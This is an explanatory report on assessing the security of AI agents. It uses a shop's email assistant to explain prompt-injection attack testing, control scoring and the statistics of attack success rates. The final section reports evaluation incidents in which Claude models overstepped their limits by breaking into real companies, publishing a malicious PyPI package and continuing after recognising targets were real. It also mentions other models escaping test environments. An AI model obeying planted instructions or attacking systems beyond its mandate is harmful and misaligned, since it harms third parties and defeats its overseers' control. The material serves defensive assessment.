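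But a hospital can't record a finding just because of the industry it belongs to. Nineteen entities use PowerShell, but they can't do so through a messaging assistant that can't run commands. Rahi and colleagues also counted every technique that ATT&CK records for an entity, so the Chinese group APT41 may never have used some of its 82 techniques on a hospital. The detection score reflects ATT&CK's documentation, and a hospital that doesn't collect the recommended logs will miss even a technique with five data sources.

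The ranking is worth checking before use. The text lists 11 entities using the Windows command shell, while the table lists 17. Either number puts the technique in Tier 1, so this error doesn't change its tier. However, the Tier 1 table also includes web shells, scheduled tasks and the theft of passwords from Windows memory, none of which meets the Tier 1 rules according to the table's own figures.

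Rahi and colleagues also link the ranking to ATLAS to cover hospitals' AI systems. They used MITRE's 33 published cross-references between ATT&CK and ATLAS directly, then matched the remaining techniques themselves by comparing tactics. They say that their own links are weaker. Only six of the 23 techniques in their table of top priorities, including PowerShell and the use of valid accounts, have a link from MITRE. The researchers inferred the other 17 links, including the one for the top technique.

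Even MITRE's cross-references can't establish the study's claim that the same attackers reach clinical AI through the same techniques, because they show only that two catalogues contain similar entries. The study gives no case in which any of the 44 entities attacked a hospital's AI system, so for now the claim is a plausible prediction.

### Attacks missing from the record

Published evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and noticing them can take months. Attackers had been hijacking exposed systems running Ray, a framework for AI workloads, for at least seven months before researchers at the company Oligo discovered the attacks. Ray's makers disputed that the underlying weakness was a flaw, so ordinary scans didn't report it. An assessor who searched for attacks on Ray during those months might have found nothing and felt reassured.

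If each attack independently has a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability that none of ten attacks does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Nobody knows what share of attacks on AI agents becomes public, but a search that finds no reports can't rule out a handful of attacks.

The healthcare study has this problem too. It contains no reconnaissance techniques in Tier 1 or Tier 2, but Rahi and colleagues warn that this isn't a reason to ignore reconnaissance. Reconnaissance leaves few traces, so few reports mention it.

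The researchers' trends over time are harder to believe. They report that initial access fell from 9.0% of technique use in 2017 to zero, and suggest that attackers have become stealthier, but attackers still had to get into hospitals somehow. They assign each technique to a single year, based on when MITRE created the entry for the earliest entity that uses it. A break-in method counted in 2017 therefore doesn't seem to be counted again in 2024, however many attackers still use it. The researchers acknowledge that their dates reflect the pace of publication as well as changes in behaviour.

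Searching several databases helps. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main public sources and considered ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but many are accidents, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The smaller AI Vulnerability Database showed only ten reports. Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that the sources are still incomplete and that many attacks go unreported.

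The record can also make a product look unusually dangerous. OpenClaw became popular quickly, and researchers published four attacks on it in ten days. If the shop had bought its email assistant from a small supplier whose software no researcher had examined, a search for that product would find no attacks, and the head of accounts might conclude that it was safer.

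## Evidence from configuration and records

The assessor can learn what to look for from published attacks, but she needs the shop's own files and logs to find out what its email assistant can read, whom it can write to and who can change that. Some of these files and logs prove much less than they seem to.

### From a policy to a log

Suppose the head of accounts claims the assistant can send email only to addresses on an approved list. The assessor might receive any of these artefacts as proof.

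| Artefact | Example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A memo forbidding the assistant to write to anyone else | Somebody made the decision | Whether anyone configured the assistant to follow it |
| Setting | An export from the running assistant with the restriction switched on | The restriction was on when somebody made the export | Whether the software obeys the setting, and whether anyone has changed it since |
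| Log | An entry from October 3 in which the send function rejected an address missing from the list | The restriction worked on that occasion | Whether it works for every kind of message |

NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* calls for assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A setting is evidence that the shop has implemented the restriction, and a log is evidence that the restriction operates. An attack test is needed to assess whether it keeps invoices away from a determined stranger. The memo is not evidence of any of these, but it is useful because it records the assistant's mandate.

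The assessor should export the settings from the running system. Developers often keep a configuration file with their code, but the assistant may be using a different version. She should also record the date of the export and who can change the settings, since an employee could later switch off a restriction that the export shows as active.

Logs have a different weakness because they record only what happened. A log with no rejected messages could mean that nobody has asked the assistant to write to an outsider, or that the restriction is off. Sending one harmless message to an address that isn't on the list would show whether the restriction is on. The assessor needs both settings and logs, because a setting applies to every message but might not work, and a log entry shows only that something worked once.

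She also has to decide how much of a long log to read. NIST describes three ways to assess a control (examining artefacts, interviewing people and testing) and lets assessors vary the depth and coverage of each. The basic level of coverage uses a representative sample. If the shop's log has 9,000 messages and she reads only the latest 50, she should say so in her finding, because those 50 may all come from one afternoon and not be representative of the rest.

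### From artefacts to a feasibility level

Huang and colleagues have a method for turning artefacts into a feasibility level for each ATLAS technique. Anyone who starts with the same scores and the same rules gets the same level. It works like this:

1. The assessor scores each control from 0 to 3. There are 62 controls, each with a place to look for evidence and a description of every score. For deleting old data, for example, 0 means no policy, 1 means that people do it ad hoc, 2 means that someone has configured a time limit, and 3 means that the limit is enforced and verified.
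2. The rules combine these scores into a strength, also from 0 to 3, for each ATLAS mitigation. Whoever sets up the assessment has already divided the relevant controls into mandatory ones, which have no substitute, and compensating ones, which are alternatives to each other.
3. The rules combine the mitigations into a feasibility level for each technique. Some mitigations are core, meaning that they block a necessary precondition or disrupt the main mechanism of the attack. Others, such as monitoring, are optional.
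4. The system's owner assigns the technique's impact separately, from 0 for negligible to 3 for severe.

The strength of a mitigation is

> μ = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

If a mitigation has no controls of one type, that type counts as 3 and so has no effect. The feasibility level is the highest level in this table whose conditions are met.

| Feasibility | Conditions |
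|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | Every core mitigation has at least 1, and either a core mitigation has exactly 1 or an optional one has 0 |
| 1 | Every core mitigation has at least 2, and either a core mitigation has exactly 2 or an optional one has 1 |
| 0 | Every core mitigation has 3, and every optional one has at least 2 |

Whether a control is mandatory or compensating, or a mitigation core or optional, is a judgement that cannot be determined from any artefact. Huang and colleagues therefore record these choices in a versioned file, along with the ATLAS release and the scoring descriptions, and include the file's version in each assessment report. If two assessors reach different levels, they can check whether they used different rules or disagree about the evidence.

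### A case for the email assistant

Suppose the shop's assessor applies these rules to invoice theft. She writes her own controls and decides that the technique's one core mitigation is limiting what the assistant can do with its tools.

| Control | Type | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on recipients | Mandatory | A setting in the running assistant | 2 |
| Limit on which mail the assistant can search | Mandatory | A written policy | 1 |
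| Scan of outgoing mail for bank details | Compensating | None | 0 |
| Approval by an employee | Compensating | A setting, and logs of requests that the employee refused | 3 |

The lowest mandatory score is 1 and the highest compensating score is 3, so the mitigation's strength is min(1, 3) = 1. A core mitigation with a strength of 1 gives a feasibility of 2.

The shop then turns the written policy on searching into a setting, which raises that control's score from 1 to 2. The strength is now min(2, 3) = 2. If the optional mitigations are also at 2, feasibility falls to 1. To get it down to 0, the shop would need both mandatory controls at 3.

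The approval step makes up for the missing scan because only the higher compensating score counts. Without the approval step, strength would be 0 and feasibility 3, however good the two limits were. But the name "compensating" is slightly misleading, since such a control can't make up for a weak mandatory one. Even a perfect approval step leaves feasibility at 2 while the search limit scores only 1.

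### Results from five projects

Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source projects, using a November 2025 release of ATLAS. Three of the projects, KServe, vLLM and TorchServe, run AI models. Ultralytics is a library for recognising objects in images, and the fifth project is a small demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. Only 15 of their 62 controls could leave evidence in a public code repository, and these 15 were relevant to 54 techniques.

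They then hypothetically raised eight of the 15 controls, including vulnerability scanning and incident response plans, to 3 to see how much the results would improve. To compare the projects, they multiplied each technique's feasibility by its impact and added up the products.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3 before | Techniques at feasibility 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
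| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The index fell for all five projects, but the worst score for a single technique stayed at 6 in each. Every technique had an impact of 2, so a score of 6 means at least one technique still had a feasibility of 3. Huang and colleagues explain that these techniques depend on core controls outside the eight they strengthened.

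KServe's index dropped by 14 because seven techniques went from feasibility 1 to 0, while the 19 most feasible techniques stayed at the same level. An owner who saw only the index might think the project had become 7% safer, so the index needs to be interpreted with care. Huang and colleagues call it a heuristic and rely more on the number of techniques at each level, which is much more informative.

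They also made two real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding one workflow that automatically lists the software's components and another that scans the code for security flaws. In each project, the feasibility of one technique fell from 1 to 0. The effect is small, but anyone can trace it to a particular file.

The evidence doesn't fully support the new scanning workflow's score of 3, which requires that scans run on a schedule and that failures block changes to the code. The only evidence listed is the workflow file. On GitHub, a repository setting outside that file determines whether a failed scan blocks a change, so an assessor would also want to see that setting or a log showing that a failed scan blocked a change.

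The same problem affects most of the study. For ten of the 15 controls, the assessors could consult only written documentation, such as a project's README file, even though Huang and colleagues define their raw data as inspectable records "rather than narrative statements of security posture". The assessors had no logs for any control, and their evidence for an audit trail was a document about logging. KServe's score of 2 for access control therefore reflects what its developers wrote about access, and a company could still run KServe with access control switched off.

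The researchers had good reason to use public repositories, because anyone can download the same version and check their work. But this limited them to assessing software. The shop's assessor has to assess a deployment, and she can ask for the settings and logs that the researchers couldn't see.

### How the grouping of controls affects the result

Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when people group the controls differently. They kept the scores and changed only how the scores combine.

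| Grouping | KServe's index before | KServe's index after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 198 | 184 |
| All controls compensating | 192 | 172 |
| All controls mandatory | 324 | 324 |

With every control mandatory, all 54 techniques had a feasibility of 3 in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. A single control with a score of 0 cancelled out everything else. The researchers suggest trying a new set of rules on a few representative projects first. If more than about 90% of techniques score 3 in most of those projects, the rules are too strict to be useful.

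This is good advice, but it only helps identify rules that fail to distinguish between projects. For a single deployment, the attack path is a better guide. Taking the lowest score makes sense when controls guard different routes, because an adversary will choose the easiest one. When controls guard successive steps of one route, the adversary has to get past all of them, so the strongest control matters most.

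The only route for the invoice theft uses both the search and send functions. If the limit on recipients rejects every outside address and nobody can switch it off, a stranger can't receive the invoices, even if the assistant can search every mailbox in the company. Under the rules, the theft would still get a feasibility of 2 because the search limit scored 1. The assessor could fix this by listing the two limits as compensating controls, so that the higher score counts.

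Core mitigations have a similar problem. If one mitigation reliably blocks a necessary precondition, the technique fails even if every other mitigation is missing. But the rules return 3 whenever any core mitigation has a strength of 0. Huang and colleagues assume that nothing can substitute for a core mitigation, which is a sensible precaution when no single control is reliable but produces a false alarm when one control completely blocks the path.

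### Agreement between assessors

The rules are deterministic, but a person still chooses the scores. To see how much this matters, a second assessor independently scored the 15 controls for both KServe and vLLM. The two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and differed by at most one level in 29 (96.7%). The exception was KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2.

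Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.73. Huang and colleagues describe the weighted results as moderate to substantial agreement.

They argue that these disagreements are unlikely to have much effect on the final levels, since nearly all are between neighbouring scores.

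But a one-level gap matters most between 0 and 1, because a mandatory control scored 0 can raise a technique's feasibility to 3. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't, so they disagreed about whether the control existed. Running the rules on both sets of scores would show how often such disagreements change a technique's feasibility.

Most disagreements arose where a project's documentation described a control but the repository had no separate artefact for it. One assessor might credit a description of vulnerability scanning, while the other might look for a file that makes the scan run. Agreement should improve if assessors record what kind of artefact supports each score.

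The scores tend to mix the strength of a control's design with whether the control is enforced. The scores for deleting old data depend largely on enforcement, but those for access control measure the strength of the design, rising from a basic login to minimal privileges with multi-factor authentication. A project could score well on access control by describing a strong design that nobody has switched on. The shop's records should therefore have separate entries for a score of 2 based on a policy and a score of 2 based on a log.

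When the evidence remained ambiguous after discussion, the assessors were supposed to keep the lower score. But the scores used for the main results match the first assessor's in all 30 cases, including five where the second assessor's score was lower. Either the assessors agreed on the first assessor's score in all five cases, or the main results use the first assessor's scores from before the discussion.

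### What the 302 proofs establish

Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to search for combinations of scores that would make the rules misbehave. It checked four properties:

- Every mitigation strength and feasibility level stays between 0 and 3 (86 proofs).
- Every combination of scores produces a feasibility level for every technique (54 proofs).
- The level returned is the highest one whose conditions hold (108 proofs).
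- Raising a control's score never raises a technique's feasibility (54 proofs).

The solver found no counterexample to any of the properties. Fifteen controls with four possible scores each have 4¹⁵ combinations, just over a billion, so this is much stronger evidence than testing a few examples. The last property is especially useful because a company would have little reason to improve a control if doing so could make its results worse.

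The proofs don't show that the levels are correct. Rules that gave every technique a feasibility of 2 regardless of the evidence could have all four properties but would be useless. The solver also can't check whether an ATLAS mitigation stops the attack, whether the chosen controls amount to that mitigation, or whether the assessor scored them correctly.

The study involved no attacks, so nobody knows whether techniques rated 3 for feasibility succeed more often than those rated 0. Researchers found the mistaken rule in MulVAL, the attack graph program, only when they compared its predictions with what attackers achieved. A proof that the rules were consistent wouldn't have revealed it.

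### What the feasibility level leaves out

The method assumes that the adversary already has the necessary position and can keep trying. Huang and colleagues chose this assumption to judge what the controls permit without guessing at anyone's intentions. They acknowledge that a given deployment may expose only some positions. A feasibility of 3 therefore doesn't fill slot A or P, and the assessor still has to find the path.

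The researchers treat missing evidence as a missing control rather than give credit for something nobody can inspect. They admit that this may overstate feasibility, since companies keep many records outside public repositories. The rule is reasonable for an auditor, but a finding should distinguish "the shop has no approval step" from "the assessor hasn't seen the approval settings", because the first calls for a new control and the second for asking whoever has the settings to share them.

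The method also seems to penalise projects for controls they don't need. Ultralytics scored at least as high as TorchServe on all ten controls that applied to both, yet it had 42 techniques at feasibility 3 and TorchServe had 30. According to the proofs, better scores can't raise feasibility, so the five controls marked "not applicable" for Ultralytics probably counted as 0. If so, the shop's original help chatbot, which has no tools, would do badly for lacking a tool approval step.

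Huang and colleagues left a technique out of the results when none of the 15 controls provided evidence for it. This was better than inventing a score, but an owner reading the results could mistake an omitted technique for a safe one.

The researchers fixed impact at 2 because a public repository doesn't show who uses the software or what they could lose, and because a constant impact ensured that any change in the index came from the controls. In a real assessment, the owner would supply the impact. For the shop, the theft of customers' bank details should score higher than the theft of a lunch menu. If people disagree on the impact, the researchers recommend recording a range and reporting the higher value.

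The stranger who emails the shop is still hard to place among the method's three classes of adversary, and the study helps little because none of its 15 controls concerns the text that a language model reads. The full list includes filters for malicious input and reviews of plugins, which an assessor could add. It also includes a control for accepting untrusted input, but its scale runs backwards, from 0 for closed to 3 for fully open, so the assessor would have to reverse the score before using it in the rules.

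### SAFE-AI and the NIST controls

An assessor who doesn't want to write her own controls can use an existing catalogue, such as NIST's SP 800-53, a general set of security controls that American federal agencies use. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), selects 100 SP 800-53 controls that matter for AI systems and matches them to threats, most of which it links to ATLAS techniques. It does this separately for four parts of a system: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the software around the model), the model, and its data.

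| | Huang and colleagues | Kressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 62 of their own | 100 from SP 800-53 |
| What the assessor does | Scores artefacts | Asks the system's owner questions about each control |
| What she gets | A feasibility level for each technique | Relevant controls and a description of the remaining risk |
| Main use | Comparing versions of a system | Planning an assessment |

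For indirect prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues list six controls, all for the AI platform: least privilege, review of audit records, restrictions on who can make changes, protection against malicious code, system monitoring and input validation. They warn that these controls offer limited protection, because instructions may come from any uncontrolled source and may not look malicious. Even if an assessor finds all six in place, they therefore have no grounds for reporting that the stranger's email is harmless.

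The list is still useful for finding gaps. NIST has standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and the low-impact set includes neither least privilege nor input validation. If the shop classed its assistant as low-impact because it "only summarises mail", it could follow the low-impact set and still miss those two of the six controls.

Kressel and colleagues also supply interview questions with fill-in-the-blank model answers. One question asks what permissions each plugin has and how the organisation prevents excessive privileges. The answer is no stronger evidence than a written policy, so the assessor should also ask to see the settings. Pillitteri provides procedures for assessing the SP 800-53 controls in a companion NIST publication, and organisations can adapt these procedures to their needs.

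Several questions concern logs. According to the model answer, logs of access to models and data must record at least the time, who accessed them and what they did. The shop's assistant acts under its own account, so its log should also identify the employee who made the request and the emails the model had read.

When an organisation uses a supplier's AI service, some of this evidence may belong to the supplier. Kressel and colleagues advise working out which parts of each control the supplier handles and which the customer must handle. The shop decides which mailboxes its assistant can search, but the supplier may hold the only log of what the model read. It is better to ask for that log before signing the contract, since the supplier may keep it for only 30 days or refuse to share it.

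## Evidence from attack tests

The shop's settings can show that a stranger's email reaches the assistant and that the send function accepts outside addresses, but not whether the model would follow an instruction in that email. The assessor assumed it would when drawing the attack graph, and an attack test checks this by observing what the model does. The test can also reveal obstacles missing from the graph, such as a mail filter that removes hidden text before the model sees it.

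A successful attack proves that the path existed at the time of the test, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because a better attacker might have succeeded.

### Designing the test

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on commercially used agents, treats the target as a combination of a scenario, a model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and workspace. Each scenario specifies a legitimate task, a harmful objective, the input that the attacker may change, and a judge of whether the attack succeeded. A test needs these four parts and a few others to support a finding about the shop's assistant.

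| Element | At the shop | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed configuration | The model version, hidden instructions, tools, memory and filters that employees use | The result describes a system the shop doesn't run |
| A stated position | Mail from an outside account, written without inside knowledge | The result applies to an adversary the shop doesn't face |
| A harm defined in advance | A dummy invoice arrives in a test mailbox outside the company | The tester counts any odd reply as a success |
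| Repeated trials | 60 attempts, each from the same saved state | One lucky refusal looks like safety |
| A benign comparison | The same messages without the planted instructions | Nobody notices that a filter also blocks ordinary mail |
| Saved traces | Everything the model read and every tool call it made | Nobody can tell a refusal from a message that never arrived |

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested a full configuration by attacking OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI says the tests covered everything from single responses to the finished product, and that the institute tested again each time OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

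Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested agents that read web pages. They defined success before trying any attack, then used a program to check the agent's answer, the state of the test environment, or both. Checking the state matters because an agent's reply may suggest it complied when it took no action, or may leave out real effects (*GreyZone*, 2026). The shop's tester should therefore look in the test mailbox. If a language model judges the results, someone should check its verdicts too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that attacks can fool such judges, and they verified their own successes by hand.

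Chen and colleagues also made a clean copy of every attacked page. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to detect planted instructions, it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A filter like that might stop many attacks on the shop, but the employees would probably switch it off within a week because of the false alarms.

Asking a model whether planted text is an attack is a poor substitute for testing the model while it does its job. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged that instruction as an attack in a separate detection test.

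### What the model did and what happened next

Suppose the shop has limited the send function to its contact list, and the tester gets these results.

| Observation | With planted instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the message | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The model tried to send an invoice to the test address | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| The send function accepted the address | 0 of 9 | No attempts |
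| An invoice arrived in the test mailbox | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The model obeyed 15% of the time, but the test didn't demonstrate any harm. If the tester reported only the 15%, the head of accounts would think that invoices had leaked. He might credit the model with preventing leaks, and remove the contact list as a nuisance, if she reported only that no invoices had leaked.

Many published success rates measure only what the model did. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the model's next turn contains the right tool call with nearly exact details. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the planted text tries to make the model record false blood pressure readings. The researchers chose goals that weren't openly malicious, so that a model couldn't resist merely by recognising danger.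 They also switched off the Gemini models' external defences. This is a sensible way to study whether models obey planted text, but it leaves out controls that might prevent harm in a deployment.

Only nine attempts reached the contact list, so the 60 trials are weaker evidence about it than they seem. The tester can check the list without relying on the model by calling the send function directly with outside addresses, including in the copy fields and in forwarded messages, and seeing whether it rejects every one.

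### How hard the attacker tries

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early demonstration of how much the attacker's effort matters. It describes tests on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. The institute's staff then worked with UK AISI to develop new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and holding back the rest. On the held-back tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's surroundings.

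Nasr and colleagues found similar jumps when they attacked published defences. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model's attention on that request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to it succeeded over 95% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

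*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another competition, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent perform a harmful action and not mention it in its reply to the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

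Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though the rate was only 0.5%. But unlike the shop's stranger, they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments. The competition has since run several more times, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest against production agent harnesses, which should come closer to real conditions.

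According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat robust models tended to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A tester with a small budget should therefore start with kinds of attack that have beaten robust models.

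Automated attackers have also improved. Chen and colleagues tested planted instructions, mostly from real websites, on seven agents. The unchanged instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. An attacker program then rewrote each failed instruction based on what the agent did. After up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the agent.

In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, 16 AI agents shared notes while they searched for attacks. Gemini 4 Argon withstood all or nearly all the attacks when earlier Gemini models ran the search. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% when allowed up to 320. One of the weaker attackers also did better when it could read Argon's reasoning, succeeding in eight of 100 scenarios compared with none when the reasoning was hidden.

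More effort doesn't always help this much. In *AutoDojo* (2026), raising the number of search rounds from 2 to 12 increased the overall success rate only from 26.0% to 30.8%. In two settings the attacker made no further progress after six rounds. A tester who stops making progress may learn more by changing the method than by repeating it.

A threat taxonomy suggests a different plan: try every technique once. *AutoPI* (2026) does this with 132 sub-techniques of prompt injection, and found a trade-off between covering more techniques and succeeding more often. Broad coverage helps a tester find out which kinds of attack work at all, but a single failed attempt is a weak reason to rule out a technique. Testers should record how many attempts they made on each technique, how they varied them, and what feedback they had, because a reported failure could otherwise mean that they tried only once.

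### How many trials are enough

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is rough for small *n* but good enough for planning.

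| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So if all 60 attempts fail, the true rate could still be about 5%. Even if the rate is only 1%, a stranger who makes 300 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. The shop has to consider how many emails its filters would let one person send, and how many strangers might try.

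The same arithmetic applies when a supplier reports no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that the same kind of attacker could break would be about 2.3%. A different attacker might do better.

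### When attempts aren't independent

The formula can be badly wrong when attempts depend on each other, as they often do. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The middle column below shows the rates we would expect if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
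|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some cases are much harder than others, so an attacker breaks the easy ones early and then keeps failing on the rest. CAISI's five hijacking tasks showed the same pattern. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files, so CAISI recommends looking at each task's result as well as the average.

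Dependence between trials can also make a test look more thorough than it was. Suppose the shop's tester writes 12 messages and sends each one five times. If every message either always works or never works, she has only 12 independent trials, and a clean result gives an upper bound of 22% instead of the 4.9% that 60 independent trials would give. Even the 22% bound assumes that her messages are typical of what an adversary would write, which is probably false if all 12 are variations on one trick.

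In the competition, one person wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Sixty failures with other templates would not have shown that this one worked. The formula also doesn't hold when an attacker learns from failures, because later attempts become more likely to succeed.

Repeating an attack is still useful. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks didn't always work again on the same model, so one failed rerun doesn't refute an earlier success. The tester should run each message several times and report the results by message, so readers can see whether nine successes came from nine messages or from two.

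### Why a supplier's rate may not transfer

The shop's supplier may offer a published success rate instead of testing, but the same model can have several very different rates.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
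| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Web pages, up to 64 adaptive attempts | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Web pages, up to 64 adaptive attempts | 65.2% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's documentation, as reported by VentureBeat. Anthropic also published the Gray Swan figures, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The web page figures are from Chen and colleagues. The numbers can differ this much without anyone being dishonest, because the tests differ in what the agent was doing, how the attacker worked, how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards were on. None of the tests used the shop's inbox, hidden instructions or contact list.

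The success rate also depends on the type of harm. Against Sonnet 5, Chen and colleagues succeeded in 40.6% of cases when the goal was only to change the agent's answer, but in 7.9% when the agent had to change something in the test environment. The lower figure is more relevant to the theft of invoices, which requires an action, but the higher one matters if employees copy suppliers' bank details from the assistant's summaries, because a false answer is then enough to misdirect a payment.

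Published rates are still useful for choosing between models if they all come from the same test. They can also give the shop reason not to rely on the model alone. To support a finding with a published rate, the assessor has to show that the supplier's test matches the deployment in the ways that matter, and running 60 trials is often easier.

### When a result goes stale

A test result applies to the configuration tested. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so the older rate would have overstated the newer model's vulnerability to them. Changing a setting can also affect the result. The same kind of rerun succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

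The shop should repeat the test after a change to:

- the model or its settings
- the hidden instructions
- the tools, their permissions or the approval step
- the memory, or the sources of text that the model reads
- the filters around the model.

A small edit to the assistant's hidden instructions is easy to miss because it doesn't look like a software update. Someone might add "always help suppliers promptly" to make the assistant more polite, and nobody can be sure how this would affect its response to a fraudster posing as a supplier. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends repeating red-team tests, especially after a structural revision. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the shop should ask for a fixed version or for advance warning of updates.

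Some test results stay valid longer than others. If the send function rejects every outside address, switching to a new model doesn't change that, although a new version of the function might. The assessor can avoid repeating every test after a change by recording which part of the system each result depends on.

A result can also become outdated when nothing at the shop has changed. Argon withstood the earlier Gemini attackers but not a stronger one, so a clean result from last year may only reflect the attackers used then. Rerunning old attacks is a useful quick check after each update, but it isn't enough. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor but was still vulnerable to new ones.

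### Permission to test

A tester needs permission from everyone whose systems she might touch. The head of accounts can let her attack the shop's assistant, but he can't give permission on behalf of the mail provider or the AI supplier.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests that reached beyond their intended targets. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

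1. In four runs, a model couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company whose web domain had the same name. It stole credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
2. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to go further into its systems.
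3. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. It found them by reviewing 141,006 saved runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything, and without the saved runs Anthropic might never have found the incidents either.

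Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is plausible for much of what happened, since the models had false information about where they were. But in all four runs of the first incident, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Testers therefore can't rely on an attacking agent to notice the boundary and stop. Such problems also occur outside companies. In October 2026 UK AISI published an investigation into its own incident, examining why Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's disclosure, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

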